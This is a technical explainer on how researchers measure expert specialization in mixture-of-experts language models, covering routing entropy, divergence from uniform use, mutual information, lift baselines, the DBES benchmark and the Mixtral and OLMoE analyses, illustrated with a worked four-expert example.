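# Measuring expert specialization in mixture-of-experts models, and what distorts the measurements

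## What experts are, and what it means to call one specialized

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which only part of the network processes any given input. Most large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) through a stack of layers. Each layer of an ordinary, or "dense", transformer has an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small learned function, called the router, that selects a few of them for each token.

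Mixture-of-experts models are attractive because they use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, which reduces computation. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) presents an open model that has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion of them on any one token. Cohere's Command A+, released in 2026, has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion.

The word "expert" suggests a division of labour, with one network for code, say, and another for Arabic. Researchers have looked for such a division and reported contradictory results. Some of the disagreement is about the models themselves, but much of it arises because researchers use "specialized" to make several distinct claims and use the same name for measures of different things.

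### Inside one layer

Take a single token arriving at a single layer. Its hidden state $x$ is a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and whatever the model has so far gathered about its context. The router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert, which gives each of the $E$ experts a score:

$$z = W_r x$$

A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

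$$g_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{E}\exp(z_j)}$$

Under top-k routing the layer keeps only the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. OLMoE keeps 8 of 64. The other experts do not run at all for this token, and that is where the saving comes from. Each chosen expert computes an output $f_i(x)$, a vector of the same length as $x$, and the layer sums these outputs by weight:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, f_i(x)$$

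Finally the model adds $y$ to the running hidden state and passes the result on. Inside an expert, current models mostly use

$$f_i(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

Here two matrices map $x$ to two lists of intermediate values. The expert applies a smooth nonlinear function (Swish) to one list, multiplies the result entry by entry ($\odot$) with the other list, and uses a third matrix to map the product back to the length of $x$. The entries of that product are the expert's neurons.

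Some models apply the softmax only to the chosen scores, and some use a sigmoid instead. Either choice changes the weights in the sum but not which experts are chosen. A larger variation is that some models have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores and add their output to the sum. Among the models that Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) study in *From Observation to Intervention*, OLMoE has no shared experts, Qwen1.5-MoE has one alongside 60 routed experts, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two alongside 64. Because a shared expert receives the same mix of text as the whole layer, routing statistics cannot distinguish it from the layer average.

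*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) explains that routers tend to collapse without some corrective, sending most tokens to a few experts and leaving the rest undertrained. Developers therefore add load balancing, which pushes the router during training towards giving each expert an equal load, meaning an equal share of all token assignments. Load balancing also lets experts on different processors work efficiently in parallel.

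Because the router is only a matrix, tokens with nearly the same hidden state must get nearly the same scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove a bound on how far apart two tokens' scores can be, given the distance between their hidden states. Tokens with very different hidden states can still go to the same experts. Which tokens an expert receives therefore depends on how earlier computation has arranged the hidden states, and that arrangement may or may not group tokens by topics a person would recognise. The arrangement also changes with depth. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a piece of code activates largely the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap shrinks in later layers.

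### Three claims under one word

Calling an expert specialized can be a claim about routing, meaning that the expert receives an unusual mix of inputs. It can also be a claim about function, meaning that the expert computes something particular. Or it can be a claim about causal role, meaning that the model depends on the expert for one kind of text and hardly at all for others.

An expert can receive different inputs from the other experts in its layer and still compute the same function. In the extreme case, if an engineer copied identical weights into every expert, the router could still send all the code to expert 1, even though any other expert would produce the same output.

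Real models show a milder version of this. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) gives each expert in OLMoE two scores from 0 to 1. The routing score measures how far the tokens an expert receives depart from the layer's usual mix, and the functional score does the same for the tokens its output promotes as continuations. Expert 60 in layer 9 receives mainly fragments of personal and place names, many of them Asian or African. Its routing score of 0.176 (on the finest grouping of the vocabulary) is among the highest in the model, but its functional score is only 0.130 because it promotes unrelated word pieces. Expert 17 in layer 15 receives tokens of all kinds and promotes closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, so it scores only 0.065 for routing but 0.349 for function. The two scores therefore measure different things, though a low functional score in a middle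 layer does not rule out useful work, because the score registers only an expert's direct effect on the next token and later layers may use its output.

An expert can also have a particular function without having a selective causal role. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) ablated (disabled) the 16 experts in Command A+ that the router favours most strongly for code. Loss on code rose by 0.49 nats (the nat is the unit of loss and entropy under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Disabling 16 random experts gave a noise band with an upper end of 0.08 nats, so the code experts do contribute to performance on code. But loss on mathematics rose too, by 0.17 nats, which is just over the limit the researchers had set in advance, one third of the increase on code.

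That is a near miss and would be weak evidence on its own. The loss on the text of the problems is less ambiguous, rising by 1.29 nats on code and 0.62 on mathematics. Of the six groups of experts, only the Arabic experts passed the strictest version of the test. The implication partly holds in reverse, because an expert that the model needs for Arabic must at least receive Arabic tokens and do something with them.

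### What researchers disagree about

Muennighoff and colleagues hold that experts specialize in domains, meaning labelled classes of text such as code or scientific papers. In OLMoE's first layer, they found an expert that receives nearly every token of arXiv papers, whereas even routing would send it one in eight. Earlier analyses of two other models, Mixtral and OpenMoE, suggested that experts specialize by a token's identity or syntactic position, largely regardless of topic. Herbst and colleagues reject both accounts and describe experts as fine-grained task specialists, such as the bracket closer above.

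Three papers from 2026 further complicate the idea that each expert has its own domain. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small "standing committee" of experts that receives most of the routing weight whatever the subject of the exam question. In *RouterInterp* (2026), Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde propose that an expert covers a bundle of narrow features with little relation to one another. They took the 20 features that best predict whether the router selects a given expert and grouped them by meaning. If each expert had one coherent domain, all 20 would fall into a single group. In gpt-oss-20b they fell into 11.3 groups on average, somewhat fewer than the roughly 16.6 expected from random assignment. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) finds domain structure among individual neurons,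 many of which belong to experts that serve several domains.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, since the arXiv result concerns routing and the bracket closer concerns function. But some of the conflict is real. Herbst and colleagues found that a single sentence describes most experts in OLMoE well, while Lasy and colleagues, studying the same model, found features scattered over about 11 groups per expert. They probably differ because they used different examples. Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested their descriptions on the passages where an expert's output was largest, whereas Lasy and colleagues asked what predicts selection in general. An expert could have a clear role in the passages where its output is largest and still be selected for many unrelated inputs elsewhere.

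The answer matters in practice. If experts are modules, an auditor can learn how a model is organised by examining them, and an engineer can remove or alter one ability by editing a few. Herbst and colleagues note that knowing what each expert does could also help someone locate and disable safety behaviour. If experts are specialized only in the routing sense, editing "the code experts" may damage the model's mathematics or have very little effect. Model compression already relies on the assumption that experts are modules. A common procedure ranks experts by how often or how strongly the router uses them and deletes the lowest, yet Engmann and colleagues found no such statistic that reliably predicted how ablating an expert would affect individual tokens.

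### The count table

Claims about routing are based on counts of the tokens a layer sends to each expert as the model processes text labelled by domain. For a given layer, let $n(e,v,d)$ be the number of times the layer sends a token of type $v$, in text from domain $d$, to expert $e$. A token type is an entry in the model's vocabulary, such as the comma, and each comma in the text is one occurrence of that type. These counts form a three-way table of expert by token type by domain.

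Leaving out an index means summing over it, so $n(e,d)$ counts everything from domain $d$ that reaches expert $e$, and $n(d)$ counts all assignments from that domain. The routing distribution of a domain is then

$$p(e \mid d) = \frac{n(e,d)}{n(d)}$$

Under top-k routing, each token adds $k$ assignments to the table, so an expert's share depends on whether its count is divided by tokens or by assignments. Muennighoff and colleagues divide by tokens, so perfectly even use of OLMoE's experts appears in their plots as 12.5% (8 out of 64) rather than 1.6% (1 out of 64).

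The table counts an expert that contributes to a token with a tiny weight $g_i$ the same as one that dominates the sum, and it doesn't record what either expert computed. Its statistics can therefore establish at most the routing claim. Establishing an expert's function requires examining its outputs, and establishing its causal role requires an intervention.

### Four measures of information

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads. For a distribution $p$ over experts,

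$$H(p) = -\sum_e p(e)\ln p(e)$$

with the convention that an expert with zero share adds nothing. Entropy is 0 when one expert takes everything and reaches its maximum, $\ln E$, when all $E$ experts take equal shares.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly one distribution $q$ serves as a forecast of another, $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_e p(e)\ln\frac{p(e)}{q(e)}$$

It is 0 only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. It depends on their order, and it becomes infinite if an expert has a zero share in $q$ but a nonzero share in $p$.

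Jensen-Shannon divergence removes both inconveniences by comparing each distribution with their midpoint $m = \frac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,m)$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to $\ln 2$, about 0.693 nats, for distributions with no expert in common. Herbst and colleagues use base-2 logarithms for the scores above, which makes the maximum 1.

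Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For expert and domain,

$$I(e;d) = \sum_{e,d} p(e,d)\ln\frac{p(e,d)}{p(e)\,p(d)}$$

where $p(e,d)$ is the share of all assignments that come from domain $d$ and go to expert $e$. It equals the entropy of the overall routing distribution minus the average entropy within domains, weighted by domain size. It is 0 when every domain uses the experts in the same proportions.

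Suppose a layer has two experts and receives equal amounts of prose and code. Prose splits 50:50 between the experts, and code splits 90:10. The entropy is 0.693 nats for prose and 0.325 for code. The divergence of prose from code is 0.511, while that of code from prose is 0.368, so the order matters. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.102, which equals the mutual information between expert and domain, as it always does for two domains of equal size.

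### The example used throughout

The worked example has four experts and uses top-1 routing, so each token makes one assignment. The text has 2,000 tokens, 1,000 of code and 1,000 of prose. For simplicity, every token is either punctuation or a word. The code has 400 punctuation tokens and 600 words, and the prose has 100 punctuation tokens and 900 words. Four routers each process the same text.

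| Pattern | Tokens | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Code | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Prose | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| B | Code | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Prose | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Code | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| C | Prose | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| D | Code, punctuation | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Code, words | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| D | Prose, punctuation | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
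| D | Prose, words | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

In patterns A, B and C, the even splits apply to punctuation and words separately. Under A, for example, experts 1 and 2 each receive 200 punctuation tokens and 300 words of code.

Pattern A is pure domain specialization. Falke and colleagues built something close to it as a reference for their experiments, with eight languages in different scripts and four of 32 experts reserved for each. Loss was lowest when they assigned only about half the tokens to their language's experts and let the router place the rest, such as digits and punctuation, freely. Pattern B leaves two experts idle, and its routing doesn't depend on the domain. In pattern C, routing doesn't depend on any property of the tokens. The router in pattern D doesn't use the domain either and separates only punctuation from words, yet expert 1 ends up with 400 tokens of code and 100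 of prose.

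## Routing entropy and distance from uniform use

Researchers use "routing entropy" for at least three quantities. Each is the entropy of a different distribution, so a low value means something different for each.

| Quantity | Formula | A low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token entropy | $-\sum_i g_i(x)\ln g_i(x)$ | The router strongly prefers a few experts for token $x$ |
| Routing entropy | $-\sum_e p(e\mid d)\ln p(e\mid d)$ | Text from domain $d$ goes mostly to a few experts |
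| Vocabulary entropy | $-\sum_v p(v\mid e)\ln p(v\mid e)$ | Expert $e$ receives mostly a few token types |

In the last row, $p(v\mid e)=n(e,v)/n(e)$ is the share of an expert's assignments that come from token type $v$. The name "routing entropy" fits the middle row best, since that row is the entropy of a routing distribution. Many papers also divide the entropy by its largest possible value, which puts the result between 0 and 1.

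### The router's confidence in one token

Per-token entropy comes from the router's softmax weights, which the count table leaves out.

Some researchers treat low routing entropy as a sign of specialization. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) includes the average per-token entropy in the training loss to minimize it, and argues that decisive routing reduces overlap between experts. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a model in which one expert handles 78% of code tokens, while function words and punctuation have high per-token entropy. It interprets the high entropy as real ambiguity about where those tokens belong. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) instead interprets low entropy as collapse onto a single expert.

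Either interpretation can be correct, because per-token entropy does not measure whether the router favours different experts for different tokens. Suppose a layer has two experts, and the router gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on a code token and 0.1 and 0.9 on a prose token. The entropy is 0.325 nats for each token, but the average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. If both tokens instead get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the per-token entropy and the entropy of the average weights are both 0.325 nats. The entropy of the average weights minus the average per-token entropy is the mutual information between token and expert. It is 0.368 nats in the first case and zero in the second, where routing has collapsed.

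*Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) therefore reports two scores built from these entropies. "Local usage" is zero when the router gives all the weight for each input to one expert, and "global usage" is zero only when that expert is the same for every input.

The emotion-recognition experiments in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, where each "token" is a whole sample, show that higher per-token entropy can accompany more differentiated routing. A change to the model raised mean normalized entropy from 0.24 to 0.54 but did not improve accuracy. In the one run plotted for each condition, a single expert dominated three of the four emotions before the change, and afterwards the emotions were spread across three experts.

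Per-token entropy also depends on the scale of the router's scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the top $k$ experts unchanged but makes the softmax much sharper, so two routers that make identical choices can have very different entropies. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compares two routers in small models with 256 experts per layer. One is the usual linear router, and the other scores experts by cosine similarity, which keeps scores within fixed bounds because it depends only on the angle between two vectors. Under the same training recipe, normalized per-token entropy averaged 0.705 with the linear router and 0.865 with the cosine router. Normalized mutual information between tokens and experts, which measures how much knowing the token helps predict the expert, was almost the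 same, at 0.512 and 0.515.

The softmax adds another complication because it makes an expert's weight depend on the other experts' scores as well as its own. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) therefore measures confidence by the raw router score, although that score still depends on scale.

Ternovtsii and Bilak call normalized per-token entropy "router saturation" and present it as following the OLMoE analysis. Muennighoff and colleagues, who wrote that analysis, instead define router saturation as the proportion of the experts chosen for a token at a training checkpoint that the final model also chooses for that token. In OLMoE this reached about 60% for the top eight experts after 1% of pretraining, against 12.5% for random routing. Under the OLMoE definition, a high value therefore means that routing has settled, while under Ternovtsii and Bilak's it means that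 the router weights the experts almost equally.

### How widely a body of text spreads

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, give a clear definition of routing entropy, with languages as the domains. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token to 8 of 128 experts per layer, on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with parallel passages in many languages. For language $s$ with $N_s$ tokens, the share of assignments that expert $e$ receives in layer $l$ is

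$$p_{l,e}^{(s)} = \frac{1}{K N_s}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\big[e \in S_l(x)\big]$$

where the sum runs over the tokens of that language, $S_l(x)$ is the set of experts chosen for token $x$, $K$ is the number chosen (8 here), and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The entropy of these shares is the layer's routing entropy, and a language's overall score is the average over layers.

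The division by $K$ is easy to forget. The paper's main text defines routing frequencies without dividing by $K$, so they sum to 8 rather than 1 and do not form a distribution. Putting them into the entropy formula would give 22.2 for perfectly even use of 128 experts, instead of the correct $\ln 128$, or 4.85 nats.

English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, had the highest routing entropy. German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Arabic were somewhat lower, and Swahili and Bengali were much lower still. Entropy stayed fairly steady through the early and middle layers, then fell towards the final layers. Parallel passages have the same content in each language but different token types, so part of the gap may come from the tokens.

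The ranking doesn't show whether Swahili has experts of its own or uses a small subset of those that English uses. Chen and colleagues treat entropy as a supplementary signal because it does not distinguish an expert that serves one language from an expert that many languages share.

Other papers compute entropy over different distributions. *MoRE* (2026) pools the whole training set and computes the normalized entropy of each layer's expert counts. This measures load balance without involving domains, and it equals 1 when every expert carries the same load. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses "routing entropy" to mean the entropy over complete paths, where a path lists the top expert in each of 24 layers. With 16 experts per layer, the maximum is 96 bits, and the two models it compares scored 21.14 and 22.20. But a sample of 7.18 million tokens cannot produce more than 22.8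 bits, even if every token takes a different path, so both scores are close to the maximum possible for that sample size.

### The token types that one expert receives

Vocabulary entropy instead measures how varied an expert's tokens are. Ternovtsii and Bilak report normalized values of 0.330 for their cosine router and 0.366 for the matching linear one, which they interpret as slightly tighter specialization under cosine routing. They call the measure "vocabulary specialization", but Muennighoff and colleagues had already used that name for the share of a token type's occurrences that go to one expert.

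A low vocabulary entropy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose the worked example has only two token types, punctuation and words. The layer as a whole receives 25% punctuation, which gives a vocabulary entropy of 0.81 bits. Under pattern A, expert 1 receives 200 punctuation tokens and 300 words, for 0.97 bits, and expert 3 receives 50 and 450, for 0.47 bits. The router in pattern A does not distinguish words from punctuation. Expert 3 receives few punctuation tokens only because prose contains few, but its low entropy makes it look like a word specialist.

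### What distance from uniform use includes

Routing entropy also lacks a baseline. In both patterns A and B, each domain's tokens split evenly between two experts, so each domain's routing entropy is 1 bit (0.693 nats), but only pattern A separates the domains.

Many researchers report the distance from uniform use instead, where a higher number means more concentration. If $u$ is the uniform distribution, with share $1/E$ for each expert, then

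$$D(p \,\|\, u) = \sum_e p(e)\ln\frac{p(e)}{1/E} = \ln E - H(p)$$

This is entropy turned upside down, and it has the same blind spot. To see what the number contains, average it over domains, weighting each domain by its share of assignments, $p(d)$:

$$\sum_d p(d)\,D\big(p(e\mid d)\,\|\,u\big) = \ln E - \sum_d p(d)\,H\big(p(e\mid d)\big)$$

Now add and subtract the entropy of the overall load, $H(p(e))$, and group the terms:

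$$= \Big[H(p(e)) - \sum_d p(d)\,H\big(p(e\mid d)\big)\Big] + \Big[\ln E - H(p(e))\Big]$$

The first bracket is the mutual information between expert and domain, by the definition in the previous section. The second is the divergence of the overall load from uniform. Therefore

$$\sum_d p(d)\,D\big(p(e\mid d)\,\|\,u\big) = I(e;d) + D\big(p(e)\,\|\,u\big)$$

The average distance from uniform use is domain separation plus load imbalance. The equation is exact for any number of domains, provided that all its terms use the same domain weights. Applied to the worked example, in bits:

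| Pattern | Entropy, code | Entropy, prose | Average distance from uniform | Mutual information | Load imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.92 | 1.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

Patterns A and B are equally far from uniform, but A's distance is all mutual information, from a perfect division of labour, while B's is all imbalance, from two idle experts. Subtracting the imbalance leaves only the mutual information. An equivalent method is to measure each domain's distance from the layer's overall load and take the average, which is exactly the mutual information.

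Subtraction doesn't remove every distortion. Pattern D has perfectly balanced load, and its small positive mutual information arises entirely because code contains more punctuation than prose.

### The DBES benchmark

*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses distance from uniform use as one of its main measures of specialization in large models. The DBES benchmark has nine data partitions covering seven domains. It takes medical questions from the development and test sets of MedQA, code from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and competition mathematics from AIME 2025. The other partitions cover school science, law, financial mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many subjects. The partitions range in size from 30 problems for AIME to 1,815 for the MedQA test set.

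For each model and partition, the researchers record which experts process the tokens that the model generates, up to 1,024 tokens per answer. They then compute five kinds of metric, one of which, Domain Isolation, compares domains with one another. Their Routing Specialization score is the distance from uniform use, averaged over the $L$ layers:

$$S_{\text{spec}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} D\big(P^{(i)} \,\|\, u\big)$$

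where $P^{(i)}$ is the routing distribution of that partition in layer $i$. All five models choose 8 experts per token. The last column below is a calculation from the routing rule and does not come from the paper.

| Model | Experts per layer | Medical (development set) | Humanity's Last Exam | Mean of nine | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 128 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 2.77 |
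| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 128 | 1.09 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 2.77 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 128 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 2.77 |
| GLM-4.6 | 160 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 3.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 256 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 3.47 |

Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models are "modular", with strongly specialized experts, while GLM and DeepSeek distribute work across their experts. The scores seem repeatable on MedQA, where the two partitions differ by at most 0.01 in every model. The two code partitions agree less well (0.44 and 0.63 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct), so it is safer to treat a score as describing a particular dataset than code in general.

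The scores are easier to picture when converted to an effective number of experts, which is the number that would give the same entropy if used evenly. For a layer with score $S$ in nats, this is $E\,e^{-S}$. Qwen's score of 0.90 with 128 experts corresponds to about 52 effective experts in a typical layer, and DeepSeek's 0.31 with 256 experts corresponds to about 188. Qwen's medical answers therefore use a much smaller fraction of the available experts, about 41% against 73%.

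Whether that concentration is domain specialization is another matter. The paper's equations support three criticisms that its authors do not make.

The most serious problem is the baseline. $S_{\text{spec}}$ measures distance from uniform use, not from the model's own average use, so the identity above applies to it, and a model that favoured the same experts on every subject would score highly. Qwen is less extreme than pattern B, since its Domain Isolation scores are also higher than DeepSeek's, but the published scores don't separate the two components.

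The results on Humanity's Last Exam give a rough idea of how much imbalance might matter. The exam mixes many subjects, and every model has its lowest score there. Using its distance from uniform as a stand-in for overall load imbalance, and subtracting that from the mean of the nine partitions, leaves 0.27 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct and 0.14 for DeepSeek-R1. The ratio between the models falls from almost three to about two. Hard exam questions are a poor sample of everything a model processes, so this estimate could be wrong in either direction. Measuring the effect of imbalance properly requires the pooled expert counts.

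There is also a correction that has no effect. The paper multiplies the counts by a factor meant to remove the influence of the number of experts and of $k$. In the notation used here, with $A_{ij}$ as the count for expert $j$ in layer $i$,

$$M_{ij} = \frac{E}{k}\cdot\frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_m A_{im}}$$

Dividing each row of $M$ by its sum then gives $P^{(i)}$. The factor $E/k$ is the same in every entry of the row, so it cancels and leaves $P^{(i)}_j = A_{ij}/\sum_m A_{im}$, the ordinary share of assignments. $S_{\text{spec}}$ is therefore not corrected for $E$ or $k$.

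The missing correction matters because the highest possible score differs between models. Under top-k routing a token can go to a given expert only once, so no expert can receive more than $1/k$ of the assignments. If every share is at most $1/k$, then $-\ln p(e)$ is at least $\ln k$ for every expert in use, and so the entropy is at least $\ln k$. The distance from uniform can therefore be at most

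$$\ln E - \ln k = \ln\frac{E}{k}$$

and a layer reaches this limit when it sends every token to the same $k$ experts. The limit is 2.77 nats for 8 of 128 experts and 3.47 for 8 of 256. The paper does not state the base of its logarithms. These figures assume natural logarithms, though the comparison between models comes out the same in any base. As a fraction of the maximum, Qwen3-30B-Instruct scores 32% on medical text and DeepSeek-R1 scores 9%. This widens the gap between them, so the unequal ceilings cannot explain why DeepSeek scores lower.

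The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3-30B is harder to interpret. The Thinking version, trained to write out long chains of reasoning, scores higher on medical text than the Instruct version, especially in the last layer (1.90 against 0.82). Wang, Lu and colleagues attribute the higher scores to that training, which they believe dedicates the final layers to hard problems. But each model generated its own text, and reasoning traces contain different words from direct answers, so the difference in scores could come from the router, the text, or both.

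The paper's robustness check does not resolve this question either. It compares the score on all tokens with the score on proper nouns and technical terms alone. For Qwen3-235B, these scores are 2.34 and 2.15, but the model never scores above 0.99 on any partition in the main results, so the check appears to use a different calculation or contain an error.

The paper's strongest claim of practical value comes from an experiment that steered medical and legal text towards selected experts during further training. Accuracy then rose from 66% to 94.48%. The researchers selected those experts using two of their other metrics, which measure routing stability, so the gain is not evidence for Routing Specialization.

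## Domain affinity scores

An expert's affinity for a domain is how much more or less the router uses that expert on the domain than a baseline predicts. Researchers compute affinity from the counts $n(e,d)$, which they normalize in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Reach is the share of a domain's tokens that go to the expert. If domain $d$ contains $N_d$ tokens,

$$\text{reach}(e,d) = \frac{n(e,d)}{N_d}$$

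Composition is the share of the expert's tokens that come from the domain:

$$p(d\mid e) = \frac{n(e,d)}{n(e)}$$

If a router selects the same expert for every token, that expert has a reach of 100% on code, law and Arabic. It therefore ranks first for every domain, although it specializes in none. Its composition matches that of the whole text, so if law supplies 5% of all tokens, it also supplies 5% of the expert's tokens.

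Composition misleads in a different way, because it is high for any common domain. If 90% of a corpus is code, an expert that is sent tokens regardless of domain still gets 90% of its tokens from code.

### Lift over a baseline

Lift is the observed share divided by the share that a baseline predicts, so a lift of 1 means no preference. Three baselines are in use:

- Uniform use predicts a reach of $k/E$ for every expert on every domain.
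- The expert's average load predicts that its reach on a domain equals its reach on all the text together.
- The corpus's domain mix predicts that an expert's composition equals $p(d)$, the domain's share of the text.

Average load and domain mix always give the same lift, even though one starts from reach and the other from composition:

$$\text{lift}(e,d) = \frac{p(e\mid d)}{p(e)} = \frac{p(e,d)}{p(e)\,p(d)} = \frac{p(d\mid e)}{p(d)}$$

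The logarithm of this ratio is the quantity that mutual information averages over all assignments. Lift over uniform use is different, because it includes the expert's overall load:

$$\frac{\text{reach}(e,d)}{k/E} = \text{lift}(e,d)\times E\,p(e)$$

The factor $E\,p(e)$ is the expert's load relative to an equal share. An expert with twice the average load on all kinds of text therefore has a lift of 2 over uniform use in every domain. The confusion between separation and imbalance that affects distance from uniform use thus also affects the scores of individual experts.

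In the worked example, uniform use predicts a reach of 25%, and code makes up half the text.

| Pattern and expert | Reach on code | Composition, code | Lift over uniform use | Lift over load or domain mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, expert 1 | 50% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| B, expert 1 | 50% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| C, expert 1 | 25% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| D, expert 1 | 40% | 80% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| D, expert 2 | 20% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

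Expert 1 has the same reach and the same lift over uniform use under patterns A and B. Only composition, or lift over the expert's own load, shows that expert 1 has no preference for code under B.

None of the baselines in the table reveals the problem with pattern D. Expert 1 handles only punctuation, and would process a comma the same way in a novel as in a program. But 80% of its tokens come from code, a lift of 1.6, so anyone looking only at the domain counts would call it a code expert.

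Lift also depends on the mix of text in the corpus. A domain can supply at most 100% of an expert's tokens, so its lift can't exceed $1/p(d)$. When code is half the corpus, the maximum is 2, which pattern A reaches. If the corpus had three times as much code, with the same amount of prose and the same router, expert 1 in pattern D would get 92% of its tokens from code, against 75% in the corpus. Its lift for code would fall from 1.6 to 1.23.

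Zhou and colleagues avoid this by comparing an expert's share of one domain's assignments with its average share across eight other domains, counting each domain equally regardless of how much text it has. In pattern D, the shares are 40% and 10%, a ratio of 4, and adding more code of the same kind does not change the ratio. They also repeat the comparison using summed routing weights instead of counts, so that an expert contributes little on tokens where its routing weight is small. A ratio of 4 by this method and a lift of 1.6 over average load can describe the same expert, so a lift is hard to interpret without its baseline.

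### Mixtral and OLMoE

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reported an influential early negative result on whether some of a model's experts specialize in subjects such as mathematics or biology. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, sends each token to two of eight experts in each of its 32 layers. The researchers ran it on validation text from the Pile, a public collection divided into labelled subsets, and plotted each expert's share of the token assignments in the first layer, a middle layer and the last.

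Jiang and colleagues were surprised to see no obvious pattern by topic. ArXiv papers, biomedical abstracts and philosophy papers had very similar profiles in all three layers. Only DM Mathematics, a synthetic dataset, differed slightly, mainly in the first and last layers. They attributed this to its artificial and narrow range of language.

Routing in Mixtral wasn't random, though. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same top-scoring expert 24% to 28% of the time, depending on the subset, compared with 12.5% under random assignment. The router was evidently responding to something in the text, and Jiang and colleagues judged from coloured text samples that it was closer to syntax than to subject.

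In September 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues applied a reach measure to both Mixtral and their own model, OLMoE. They call it domain specialization and define it as

$$\text{Domain specialization}(E_i, D) = \frac{N^{(k)}_{E_i,D}}{N_D}$$

where $N^{(k)}_{E_i,D}$ is the number of tokens from domain $D$ that have expert $E_i$ among their top $k$, and $N_D$ is the number of tokens in the domain. Even use gives 2/8, or 25%, in Mixtral, against 12.5% in OLMoE.

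These figures are easy to misread alongside the earlier paper, because Jiang and colleagues also draw their chance line at 12.5%. But they plot shares of assignments, so an average Mixtral expert is at 12.5% in their plots and at 25% in those of Muennighoff and colleagues. The maximum reach of 100% is also eight times chance in OLMoE but only four times chance in Mixtral.

OLMoE's experts were used at rates far from chance on distinctive kinds of text, especially arXiv papers and GitHub code. One first-layer expert received nearly every arXiv token, giving it a lift over uniform use close to the maximum of 8. Use was much more even on C4, a broad crawl of the web. In layer 7, the same experts were often active on both GitHub and arXiv, so specialization didn't always follow the domain labels. Mixtral's experts were each used for about 25% of tokens, the rate expected by chance, in every layer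 and domain.

Muennighoff and colleagues compare each expert's use with uniform use, so an expert that receives many tokens overall can look specialized. This probably matters little for OLMoE, because web pages made up about 95% of its pretraining tokens. If web tokens are spread fairly evenly across the experts, the overall loads must be fairly even too.

In the same data, arXiv supplied 21.1 billion of roughly 4,060 billion pretraining tokens, or 0.5%. If the arXiv expert carries an average load on that mix, its composition is about $8 \times 0.5\%$, or 4%. About 96% of what it processes would then come from elsewhere, even though nearly all arXiv text goes to it. Whether to call it an "arXiv expert" depends on whether the name should describe where arXiv text goes or what the expert mostly processes.

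Muennighoff and colleagues infer that OLMoE's experts hold largely distinct knowledge, while Mixtral's probably hold similar knowledge. Reach can't support either inference, because it measures only what the experts receive.

### Did Mixtral start from copies?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral was "upcycled" from Mistral 7B, a dense model, and that this made its experts similar. In upcycling, developers copy the dense model's feed-forward network into every expert and then continue training. Experts that start out identical may never become very different. OLMoE's experts, by contrast, were trained from scratch.

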